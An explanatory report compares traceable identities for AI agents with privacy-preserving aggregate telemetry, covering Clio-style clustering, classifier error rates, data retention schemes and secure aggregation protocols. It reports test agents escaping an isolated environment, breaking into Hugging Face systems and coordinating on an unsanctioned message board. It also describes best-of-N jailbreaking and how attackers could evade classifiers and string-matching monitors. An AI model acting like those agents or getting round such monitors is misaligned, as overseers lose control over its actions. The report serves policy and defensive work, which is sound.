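# Privacy-preserving aggregate telemetry as an alternative to individually traceable AI agents

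## What governments want to know about AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on outside systems. An agent can book a flight by searching airline sites, picking a seat and paying, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about flights. Agents can do harm quickly, through misuse or malfunction, and governments want early warning of it. One proposal is to make every agent traceable, so that someone with the right records can link it to the person or organisation responsible. A rival proposal, privacy-preserving aggregate telemetry, is to collect only protected statistics about what agents do, without identifying individual agents. Telemetry is data about a system's activity that software collects and reports automatically.

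### Four kinds of warning

The case for monitoring agents rests on speed and scale. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that an agent can take several consequential actions before any human notices. It may let untrained people carry out harmful projects that once required expertise. It may also start further agents, each of which can fail or be compromised by an attacker. Groups of agents can create feedback loops, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Other harms emerge slowly. If hiring agents share a bias, the worst effects may be visible only when someone looks across many companies.

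These worries call for four different kinds of warning, and a method that serves one can be useless for another.

A government may want to notice a surge in a known kind of dangerous activity. For example, the number of agent sessions that probe hospital networks for weaknesses might double within a month. Because this category is already defined, counting the sessions is enough to detect the surge, without identifying who ran them.

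A government may want to notice new ways of using AI agents. These uses can't be counted until a person or program has looked at the activity and recognized that some of it is similar enough to form a category.

A government may want to detect a single catastrophic attempt, such as one user steering an agent through the steps of making a pathogen. That session would be hard to detect from a weekly count of biology sessions, which it might raise from 40,000 to 40,001.

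After an alarm, the government will want to find and stop the agent responsible. This requires a link from the activity to someone who can switch the agent off, but the link doesn't have to be a name. For example, a provider (a company that runs an AI model and serves it to users) can suspend an account without revealing whose it is.

The victim of an attack by AI agents can know about it days before the public learns whose agents they were. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts that on July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The public learned whose they were on July 21, when OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. The research organisation METR later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack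 and that more than 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate. Because these were test agents, statistics on customers' usage would have left them out.

### The identity answer

Chan and colleagues assess three measures for making agents visible, without urging immediate adoption. The first is the agent identifier, a label that tells others which agent they are dealing with. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a bank's software. It may reveal only that some agent is involved, or it may identify a particular one. It can also carry what the paper calls an agent card, which describes the underlying model, the goals and permissions of this copy, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator that hears of an agent running financial scams could match the identifier on the transactions to the card, then ask the company that runs the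 agent to investigate or shut it down. The regulator could not do this with a label that reads only "AI agent", so an identifier does not by itself make an agent traceable.

Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks what looks wrong, without needing a stored record. Some cloud companies have offered business customers service without logs, on condthat automated abuse monitoring stayed on. Because the software must decide immediately, it suits clear rules, such as a limit on which tools an agent may use. It can also compare agents to detect when thousands of them are moving money quickly, which could overload a market even though one agent doing so may be harmless.

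Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events afterwards. They range from brief summaries or samples to a full transcript of what the agent did. Some harms surface only after an agent has stopped running, which is a reason to keep logs for a long time. Keeping them that long also makes logs the most intrusive of these measures.

Collecting records and letting a government see them are separate decisions. Chan and colleagues describe three levels of access. Aggregated access gives only summary statistics, de-identified access gives individual records without the users' identities, and identifiable access gives individual records with the identities included. An official might see all the records, only those that match an approved search, or only specified ones after showing a compelling reason. Chan and colleagues recommend the least access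 that serves a legitimate purpose.

Regulators sometimes need names even to detect a problem. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, collects identifying information on traders whose positions exceed a set size so that it can add up each trader's positions across several brokers. Without that information, a large position split among brokers would look like several small ones.

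### Two proposals from June 2026

Estonia and a United States senator both put forward schemes for agent identity in June 2026. Neither is mainly a warning system.

The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed "AI ID codes" for agents that act for people, companies or organisations. The stated aim was to give agents limited and auditable powers. An agent might be allowed to view data but not to pay, or to spend only up to a fixed sum. Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’* described the plan as closer to a tracking system that would identify whoever was behind an agent.

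The draft law was narrower than either description. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), it would at first let each individual register one agent, while companies, which the initial plan had included, would have to wait. A shared register would link the code to the person, and authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. Economy minister Liina Vahtras said the codes would not give agents identities of their own. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, called the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous in eleven pages of criticism. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said registration would not make an agent secure without strong authentication and a way to sign.

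*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet nevertheless approved the bill on November 12. Both accounts say the law would let people register. That may help an honest user show a bank which actions were the agent's, but somebody planning an attack has no reason to sign up.

Senator Mark Warner's draft bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), focuses instead on competition among consumer agents. It would give users the right to send an agent of their choice to online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The accompanying press release, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), describes a federal registry of trusted agents. However, the draft would register whoever operates or offers the agents with the Federal Trade Commission, including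 users who run one for personal use, and would not create an entry for each agent. Platforms would need a way to verify that a request was made on a user's behalf.

Agents would also have to keep real-time records of their actions for the user, who could ask to see them and tell the agent to delete them. This makes the records a poor tool for investigating that user. Platforms would have to report suspected breaches of their security standards to the Commission, which is the closest the bill comes to a warning system. Warner formally introduced the bill on July 21, the day OpenAI identified its agents as the Hugging Face intruders, and cited that incident. But those agents were not shopping or managing accounts for a consumer, and registration under this bill or the Estonian one would not have covered them.

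### Records of an agent are records of its user

Chan and colleagues themselves raise the main civil-liberties objection to traceable agents. If agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents may amount to information about the people. Vahtras, explaining the need for regulation, said Estonians already use agents to go through their email and review their bank balances. A complete log of such an agent's activity would show much of its owner's private life. It would also be easier to obtain than the same facts about a person acting alone, since the activity of many users passes through one provider. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse the provider's position for unjustified surveillance.

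The objection is stronger for some measures than for others. A label that only marks a request as automated reveals little, but a log of someone's correspondence can reveal a great deal even with the name removed, because the content may identify the writer. Chan and colleagues respond by tying data collection to risk, so that an agent handling dangerous chemicals would face more scrutiny than one booking holidays. That reduces the number of people under observation, but someone must still decide in advance which activities are risky, and the list may not cover new kinds of misuse.

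### The aggregate answer

Much of what a government wants to know about AI use does not concern any particular person. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that tests before release cannot fully predict what happens once people use a system, and they list figures that governments could start requesting from companies. Their model is partly the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. The requests could be voluntary or compulsory; voluntary ones are quicker to adapt, but the most cooperative companies may then supply most of the data. The list covers language-based AI in general, and these entries bear most directly on agents:

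| What a government could request | What it could show | Drawback that Stein and colleagues name |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | How widely AI applications are spreading | Coarse; a survey may be enough |
| Volume of use by sector | Heavy reliance on AI in critical sectors | May reveal commercially sensitive gaps in the market |
| Intended use, such as CV screening or therapy | Which uses regulators should look at first | Also commercially sensitive |
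| Degree of tool use, such as web browsing | How far systems could operate on their own | Details of the tools may be proprietary |
| Declined requests and closed accounts | Scale of misuse and strength of safeguards | Companies gain a reason to detect less; attackers may learn from the figures |
| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Effects such as over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy concerns; consent skews the sample |

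Declined requests and closed accounts come closest to warning of a surge in known misuse, but a rise in either could mean more misuse or a better filter. A breakdown by intended use will miss a new use while it is counted under "other". The chat logs could reveal a new use, but they are individual records rather than statistics, and few people planning harm would consent to share them. No entry in the table would identify a single catastrophic attempt or the agent behind it. Stein and colleagues designed the list to provide evidence for managing the risks of AI across society, not for that purpose.

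Plain totals can also reveal information about individuals. If a table shows that one user in a small town asked about a rare disease, the neighbours may guess who it is. Three techniques let a government or the public learn something about the group as a whole while limiting what they can learn about individuals or companies.

Differential privacy guarantees that a published result is almost as likely whether or not any one person's data was included. Two numbers, epsilon and delta, set the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values mean more privacy. The usual method is to add a small random error to each figure before publication, so that a true count of 4,210 might appear as 4,203 or 4,216. A jump from 4,000 cases to 8,000 would still stand out against errors of that size, but a jump from none to one would not, because the guarantee is meant to hide the presence of a single person.

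Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method for companies that do not want to show their figures to each other or to the state. It reveals the sum of their figures without revealing any individual figure. In a simple version, each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its report and the other subtracts. Each report then looks meaningless, but the random numbers cancel in the total. This partly addresses the concern about commercial secrets that recurs in Stein and colleagues' list. The total is exact, but if it covers very few people, it can still expose them unless the companies also add noise.

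In a sampled audit, an auditor closely inspects a randomly chosen part of all activity. Because the auditor reads what the agents did, they can recognise a kind of misuse that nobody had thought to count. Random selection keeps officials from choosing whom to look at, but the people in the sample lose their privacy to the auditor. An audit of one session in a hundred will almost certainly include at least one case of a practice that occurs in a thousand sessions, but it has a 99% chance of missing any particular session.

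Neither paper proposes such techniques as a full replacement for agent identity. Chan and colleagues mention differentially private statistics in a single clause, as one way to protect records already collected, and they expect agent identifiers to supply some of the summary statistics. Stein and colleagues want companies to report certain figures, but they also recommend that governments support identifiers that show which developer is accountable for an agent. A government that relied only on protected statistics and audits would go further than either paper, and it would need another way to find and stop an agent.

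## Reading and labelling agent activity before it can be counted

A provider can measure some things about AI agents without reading what they did, such as the number of runs (a run is one agent's work on one task, from start to finish), how long they took, and how often agents opened a web browser. It can't count dangerous runs this way, because legitimate and dangerous runs can contain identical commands. For example, an agent that scans a hospital's network for weaknesses may be working for a security firm that the hospital hired or for an extortion gang. A person or a program has to read each run, with its instructions and context, and label it before the provider has a count that it can add noise to, combine with other companies' figures, or send to a government.

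Aggregate telemetry therefore moves the inspection of content to the provider rather than removing it. This may still be a large gain for privacy, because the provider's computers usually handle the text anyway to answer it, and an AI model can read it without any employee seeing the result. But users have to trust the provider's controls, and every labelling mistake passes into the statistics.

### How Clio sorts conversations

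Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built a system for this purpose called Clio. It has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the software turns a sample of conversations into a browsable map of what people use Claude for, in five steps:

1. Clio extracts several attributes, called facets, from each conversation. Ordinary code computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. A Claude model reads the conversation to work out the others, such as what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out private details.
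2. Another model converts each short summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the summaries into a preset number of clusters, sometimes many thousands. It assigns each summary to the nearest of a set of centre points, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats.
3. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few accounts or too few conversations. This minimum is the suppression threshold.
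4. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details. It also arranges the clusters under broader headings.
5. Claude audits the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

For example, one user in a public dataset asked for a caption for a video on why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio placed the request in a cluster about social media captions, within the broader category of social media content, which was itself under digital marketing. An analyst using the research version sees the headings and cluster sizes, but not the request.

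Nobody has to define the clusters beforehand, so Clio can reveal new uses of AI that officials had not thought to ask about. However, its privacy guarantee is weaker. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply differential privacy to rich written descriptions, so they relied on several layers of protection and tested the output. Outsiders have since audited and attacked such summaries.

The 2024 validation tested whether Clio could recover a known mix of topics. The team generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages across 20 broad categories. Clio summarised and clustered them without knowing the categories, then assigned each cluster to the category that fitted best. It placed 94% of the chats correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84%. The team attributed some of the drop to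 overlapping categories and to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the artificial chats worse.

Those results are good for mapping common topics but reveal little about rare events, because an average category in the test held about a thousand chats. People also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. An agent's run can be much longer than a chat and may contain one dangerous step among hundreds of harmless ones. When the model left something out, though, it typically kept the more harmful requests.

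Anthropic warns against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), written for outside researchers, explains that the prompts favour recall over precision, meaning they aim to catch as many harmful conversations as possible even if they also flag harmless ones. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where nothing went wrong. Two analyses of the same data will also produce different clusters. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends classifiers, which sort each conversation into fixed categories. A government would probably need clustering to discover new kinds of misuse and classifiers to count them once they are known.

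Mistakes in reading or labelling are hard to spot from outside. When three research groups studied Claude usage in 2026, some of their questions worked well on a public dataset but produced misleading categories on real traffic. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers could not read the underlying conversations to find out why.

### The version that stopped abuse

Analysts using the research version of Clio cannot look up the accounts behind a worrying cluster. Anthropic uses a different version for safety work. Tamkin and colleagues explain that this version omits the suppression threshold and the final audit, and that a small number of authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts.

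The paper describes three cases in which this led to enforcement. In the first, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. In the second, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to obtain sexually explicit role-play. In the third, several accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude. Simple text matching would have missed some of these schemes, but Clio could detect them because it grouped conversations by meaning.

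Anthropic also applied Clio to early agents. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did this. Staff used the results to adjust safeguards and act against accounts that broke the rules.

This is good evidence for looking at patterns across users, but much weaker evidence for anonymous statistics. Clustering drew attention to the abuse, but ending it required staff who could read flagged conversations and trace them to accounts. The research version would have hidden a ring of five accounts if its threshold were higher than five. Even the safety version depends on repetition, and Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

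Both versions also leave out some traffic. The results published in 2024 cover only individuals on the Free and Pro plans. They exclude business customers, including everyone who used Claude through its API, the interface that lets other software call the model. Safety runs include some API traffic but exclude certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations whose agreements forbid Anthropic to retain their data. The 2026 studies covered chats and Claude Code, a coding agent, but again excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. Companies build their own agents on the API, so the published summaries miss much of the activity a government would most want to count.

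### Ten dangerous runs among 100 million

Suppose providers serve 100 million agent runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A classifier reads every run and flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

On an average day it flags 9.9 dangerous runs and about 100,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 10,000 is correct. At five minutes per flag, checking a day's flags would take more than 1,000 people working eight hours each.

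Counting the flags without checking them does not get around the problem, because the number of false flags varies by chance. If every harmless run has the same independent probability of a false flag, the standard deviation, the usual measure of such variation, is

√(100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 316.

On about a third of days, then, the count will be more than 316 above or below its average. The dangerous runs contribute 9.9 flags, about 3% of one standard deviation. If dangerous runs doubled to 20, the expected total would rise from about 100,010 to 100,020, a change nobody could detect. If the government set its alarm at three standard deviations above the average, it would get a false alarm about once every two years. About 960 extra dangerous runs in one day would give that alarm an even chance of going off.

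Counting for longer helps little, because over *n* days the extra flags from a doubling grow in proportion to *n*, while chance variation grows in proportion to √*n*. The extra flags would take about 9,200 days, or 25 years, to reach three times the chance variation (9.9*n* = 3 × 316√*n*).

Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that the rate of false flags never changes. If a popular new course in network security raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.101%, the daily count would rise by 1,000, a hundred times the number of dangerous runs. The ten dangerous runs would not be visible even in the exact count, before anyone adds noise for differential privacy.

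The same classifier would work well for a common kind of misuse. If 100,000 runs a day were sending fraudulent emails and that number doubled, the count would rise by 99,000, far too large a rise to be chance.

Real classifiers do not make their mistakes at random either. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how worrying the conversations in a sample of 500,000 were, and compared its ratings with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across clusters, the two were fairly well correlated (0.71). But the classifiers wrongly flagged people seeking advice on their CVs, programmers asking security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. A count based on those flags might rise when more graduates apply for jobs, even if misuse has not increased.

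The misses also followed patterns. The classifiers often let through translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme content, and 31% in another about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These comparisons treat one AI model's ratings as correct, so they are a better guide to where the classifiers fail than to how often.

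### Getting fewer false flags

The most direct remedy is to have a slower, more capable model or a person reread only the runs that the first classifier flagged. The table continues the example with the same alarm threshold of three standard deviations and assumes that the second reviewer keeps 99% of the correctly flagged dangerous runs.

| Method | Dangerous runs flagged per day | False flags per day | Chance variation per day | Time to notice a doubling from 10 to 20 |
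|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 9.9 | 100,000 | 316 | 25 years |
| Second review wrongly confirms 10% of false flags | 9.8 | 10,000 | 100 | 2.6 years |
| Second review wrongly confirms 0.1% of false flags | 9.8 | 100 | 10 | About 10 days |

The last row requires the second reviewer to be almost as good on the hard cases as the first was on ordinary traffic. This is a demanding assumption because the runs that reach the second stage are the ones that look dangerous, and two models with similar training may misread the same legitimate security test. But a hundred flags a day is few enough for people to read them all, so they don't have to infer the dangerous runs from a total.

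Error rates have fallen in Anthropic's own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that a filter against help with chemical, biological and similar weapons raised the share of real traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that refused 0.05% of real traffic. It screens everything with a classifier that needs little compute, uses one that needs more for whatever looks suspicious, and judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. This is a large improvement, but at 100 million runs a day, a rate of 0.05% would still affect 50,000 runs daily.

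Some filters are much broader. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has safeguards that can block queries about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to another model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in under 5% of sessions, which could still be almost 5 million in every 100 million. A company can accept a filter this broad when the user still gets an answer from the other model. But a government that counted these diversions would probably be counting mostly ordinary scientific and security work.

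Narrower categories produce fewer false flags because fewer innocent runs resemble them. Very few legitimate runs would match "encrypts a stranger's files and demands payment", whereas "cybersecurity" covers the work of every network administrator. If only one run in a hundred came near the narrow category and the error rate among those stayed at 0.1%, the 100,000 false flags would shrink to 1,000. The error rate would probably rise, though, since the remaining runs are the ones most easily confused with runs that belong in the category.

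Reading more of what an agent did can improve both precision and recall. A request to explain a software flaw is weak evidence of misuse unless it is followed by something like a scan of a company's servers and a draft ransom note. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Each variation might pass as a clumsy question, but a few hundred in a row are very unlikely to be accidental. Malfunctions can also take several steps to show. For example, a classifier can detect that an agent kept working after its user told it to stop only if the classifier's input includes that instruction.

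Longer runs cost more to read. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81, assuming about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). At that rate, processing 100 million such conversations a day would cost about $49,000. If each were instead an agent run of 100,000 tokens, the first reading alone would cost about $2.5 million a day at the same 2024 prices. A provider may prefer to read a small sample, but that sample could miss all ten dangerous runs.

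### Zero data retention

Reading related requests together also requires someone to store them, but many business customers have negotiated zero data retention, under which a provider does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing them. The provider may still keep the labels. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements, so it can still count flags. But it cannot go back to check whether a flag was correct, or search last month's runs for a kind of misuse it learned about today.

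In June 2026 Anthropic decided that this was too little for its most capable models and required 30 days of retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including for customers who used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By default no employee could read the stored text, but approved reviewers could see content that automated systems had flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Companies in regulated industries objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule led companies including Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models.

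OpenAI and Anthropic then proposed leaving the text with the customer and having software inspect it there. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's staff receive an alert's category and severity, but none of the content. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* followed with a similar scheme. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen passwords, and send the flags to the customer.

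According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule was still the default for the Fable and Mythos models in November 2026. Eligible customers could temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications while the new system rolled out. The arrangements differ in what they leave for anyone to count:

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who may read it | What remains to count |
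|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | With Anthropic or its cloud partner for at least 30 days | Automated systems; approved staff in limited cases | Labels, which Anthropic can check or revise while it holds the text |
| Anthropic's zero data retention | Anthropic does not store it | Automated systems, during processing | Results of safety classifiers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's own cloud, if the customer chooses | Automated systems; customer's staff | Flags, which go to the customer |
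| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys | Automated systems; customer's staff | Category and severity of each alert |

OpenAI's scheme is close to what aggregate telemetry needs, since the provider holds little more than a labelled alert. A government could ask for the monthly total in each category. Where the flags go to customers, the government might have to collect totals from thousands of companies or require the provider to keep its own count.

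Alerting the customer makes sense when a thief has stolen its password or an employee is misusing its account. If the company is a front for the attackers, the alert only warns them. Providers have kept some power to act in such cases. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers on the temporary arrangement. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged. This safeguard requires OpenAI to know which customer to notify.

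The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention never applied to OpenAI's consumer plans (Free, Plus, Go and Pro). Even for businesses with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires it to report them.

### When the provider cannot read the runs

Under zero data retention, the provider promises not to keep the requests and answers it processes. Private inference prevents the provider from reading them at all. It runs the AI model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read.

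Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes one such system, which runs Gemini models for features on devices such as Pixel phones. Before sending anything, the phone checks cryptographic evidence that the server is genuine and runs approved software. It then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected environment. Relays run by other companies hide the phone's internet address. A separate server checks that the device is entitled to use the service and issues an anonymous token, so the request doesn't carry the user's identity. The system discards the data when the session ends, and its design gives Google's administrators no access, even in an emergency. Apple makes similar promises for Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and lets outside researchers inspect the software.

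If providers ran agents this way, they could no longer see the activity that Clio and the classifiers depend on. They would know how busy their machines were, but not whether agents were planning holidays or probing hospital networks.

A provider could restore part of that view by putting the classifier inside the sealed environment. The classifier would read each run before the system deleted it, count it under the right category, and release only the totals. Google already uses the building blocks for this to gather statistics from Private AI Compute. Open-source software processes the individual data in trusted execution environments, and the company receives only anonymous results, such as totals with differential privacy. Google has also used related methods to summarise AI use. Clustering could in principle run in the same sealed environment if the system kept the summaries long enough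 to compare them.

A sealed classifier would restore only part of the provider's original view. No employee could check whether it was right about a flagged run, so the provider would have to estimate the classifier's errors from artificial runs or runs that users volunteered. Under Google's design, which deletes data after each session and separates it from identity, the classifier could not link the parts of an attack spread over several days. OpenAI's option of storing encrypted text under the customer's keys would solve that, but it requires keeping the text. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

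The provider has to update the classifier as misuse changes, but users' assurance depends on knowing what the sealed software does. A provider that can replace the classifier without telling users could start counting political opinions instead of cyberattacks. If the provider publishes every version in full, attackers can test their runs against the classifier until it labels them harmless. Independent auditors could inspect each version confidentially, but users would then have to trust the auditors.

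A sealed classifier could also stop a run immediately without revealing whose it was. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would interrupt about 100,000 harmless runs a day, and the provider could review a complaint only if the user chose to share the text.

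## Adding up reports from several companies without exposing any one of them

Each provider can label and count only its own customers' agent runs. A government would learn more from the total across providers, because a rise too small to notice at one provider may be clear when all the counts are added together. But providers may not want to reveal their separate counts, because others could use them to guess how many customers they have and how well their filters work.

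Secure aggregation adds up the companies' counts while keeping each one hidden. In the simple version, each pair of companies shares a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel in the total. If one company fails to report, its random numbers no longer cancel and the total becomes meaningless. A common alternative uses two servers run by organisations that don't share data with each other.

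### Three providers and two servers

Suppose three providers flagged 4, 0 and 9 runs yesterday. Each splits its figure into two random-looking numbers, called shares, using arithmetic that wraps around at 101 as a clock wraps around at 12, so that 105 becomes 4. The first provider picks 57 at random for server A and sends 48 to server B, because 57 + 48 = 105. The others do the same:

| Provider | Flagged runs | Share for server A | Share for server B |
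|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 57 | 48 |
| Second | 0 | 23 | 78 |
| Third | 9 | 90 | 20 |
| Sum, wrapped at 101 | 13 | 69 | 45 |

Each server publishes only its sum. Anyone can then add 69 and 45 to get 114, which wraps around to 13.

A single share reveals nothing about a provider's figure, since server A was equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 100 whatever that figure was. Anyone who combined the shares from both servers could recover every figure, so the organisations running the servers must be independent. Two companies in the same country may not be independent enough if one court order could compel both to hand over their shares.

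### Stopping absurd values

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) extends this scheme to fix a serious weakness. Because neither server can read the figures, a participant could ruin the total by submitting a nonsensical one. The paper's example is a car that reports a speed of 100,000 km/h. In Prio, each participant also sends a proof that its figure is within an allowed range. The servers can check this proof without learning the figure.

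Suppose the range is 0 to 15. The check then works roughly as follows:

1. The provider writes its figure in binary, so 9 becomes 1001, and splits each digit into shares. Four binary digits cannot express a number above 15, so the servers only need to confirm that each digit *b* is 0 or 1. This is true exactly when *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0.
2. Each server can add shares by itself, but it can't multiply two hidden numbers. The provider therefore does the four multiplications. It constructs a polynomial *f* that passes through the four values of *b* and another, *g*, that passes through the four values of *b* − 1. Their product, *h*, passes through the four answers. The provider gives each server a share of *h*, along with shares of two random values that keep *f* and *g* from revealing the digits.
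3. The servers work out their shares of *f* and *g* from what they already hold. They choose a random point *r*, which the provider doesn't know, and test whether *h*(*r*) = *f*(*r*) × *g*(*r*). They also check that the four answers are zero.

If the provider lied about *h*, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials of degree at most 8, so they can agree at no more than 8 points. With only 101 possible points, a lying provider would have up to an 8% chance of passing the check, so real systems use a far larger range of numbers.

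The proofs take fairly little computation. Running on five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a system that used conventional cryptographic proofs was 267 times slower.

Range checks limit false reports less effectively with a few large companies than with millions of cars. If the largest provider might honestly flag 50,000 runs a day, the range has to extend to 50,000, so a small provider could overstate its figure by tens of thousands. The servers could set a separate limit for each company, but only if they knew roughly how large its figure should be.

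Prio keeps each company's figures private as long as at least one server is honest, but the total is reliable only if all the servers are. A dishonest server could hide a surge in attacks by subtracting 1,000 from its sum.

### The Distributed Aggregation Protocol

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is turning this approach into a common protocol. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) defines how clients send shares to two servers, the leader and the helper, and how a collector obtains the total. Each client sends both shares through the leader but encrypts one so that only the helper can read it. For agent monitoring, the clients could be AI providers and the collector a government agency.

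The servers reject duplicate reports and withhold a total until the batch reaches a minimum size. They do not add reports to a batch after releasing its total, because comparing the old and new totals could expose the late reports.

Draft 20 came out on October 21, 2026, and was not yet a standard. It depends on another draft, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), which specifies the cryptography, including an improved version of Prio. That second draft went to a poll of the Internet Research Task Force's steering group on October 18.

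The protocol is already in production. *Production Multi-Party Computation via the Distributed Aggregation Protocol* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) describes Divvi Up, a service that the Internet Security Research Group runs for Firefox and other applications. They say that by June 2026 it had processed 4.5 billion reports over more than three years, with bursts of 450 million a week. They estimate that a helper server handling 100 million reports a week would cost about $2,000 a month.

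Adding up figures from three companies would involve far fewer clients than the large number that Geoghegan and colleagues specify for reasonable privacy. Providers could send one report per run instead of one per company. At 100 million runs a day, this would cost about $14,000 a month for the helper if costs rose in proportion to the number of reports. But a batch of a million reports might then come entirely from one company. It would meet the minimum batch size and still reveal that company's figure, unless the servers also checked how many companies had contributed.

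### Finding common strings without a list

Secure totals need categories that everyone agreed on beforehand, so they would not show, for example, that thousands of agents had begun visiting the same malicious web address if nobody had thought to count it. In cryptography, the private heavy-hitters problem is the task of finding such common strings without learning what any participant submitted.

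Boneh, Boyle and colleagues (2020), in *Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters*, present a system called Poplar that builds up common strings one binary digit at a time. Suppose seven agents submit three-digit strings. Three submit 101, and the others submit 100, 110, 011 and 000. Two servers want every string that more than two agents submitted:

- Five strings begin with 1 and two with 0, so the servers drop everything beginning with 0.
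- Four of the remaining strings begin with 10 and one with 11, so they drop 11.
- Three of the remaining strings are 101 and one is 100, which leaves 101 as the answer.

The servers extend only the beginnings that are still common, so they don't have to go through all possible strings. They compute each count from shares, so they can't see who submitted what, but they do learn the intermediate counts, such as that four strings began with 10. Boneh and colleagues set a limit on this extra leakage and explain how to protect the counts with differential privacy.

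In one test, 400,000 clients each held a string long enough for a 40-character domain name. Two servers on opposite sides of the United States took 54 minutes to find the strings held by more than 0.1% of clients (more than 400 clients). A malicious client could disrupt the result only by lying about its own string.

Poplar would be useful against agents that share a server address or an identical malicious file. But it matches exact strings rather than grouping by meaning, as Clio does, so an attacker could evade it by giving every agent a slightly different address. The IETF's draft also lets servers aggregate each report only once. Poplar has to count the same reports again at each step of its search, so an application would have to relax that rule to run the full search.

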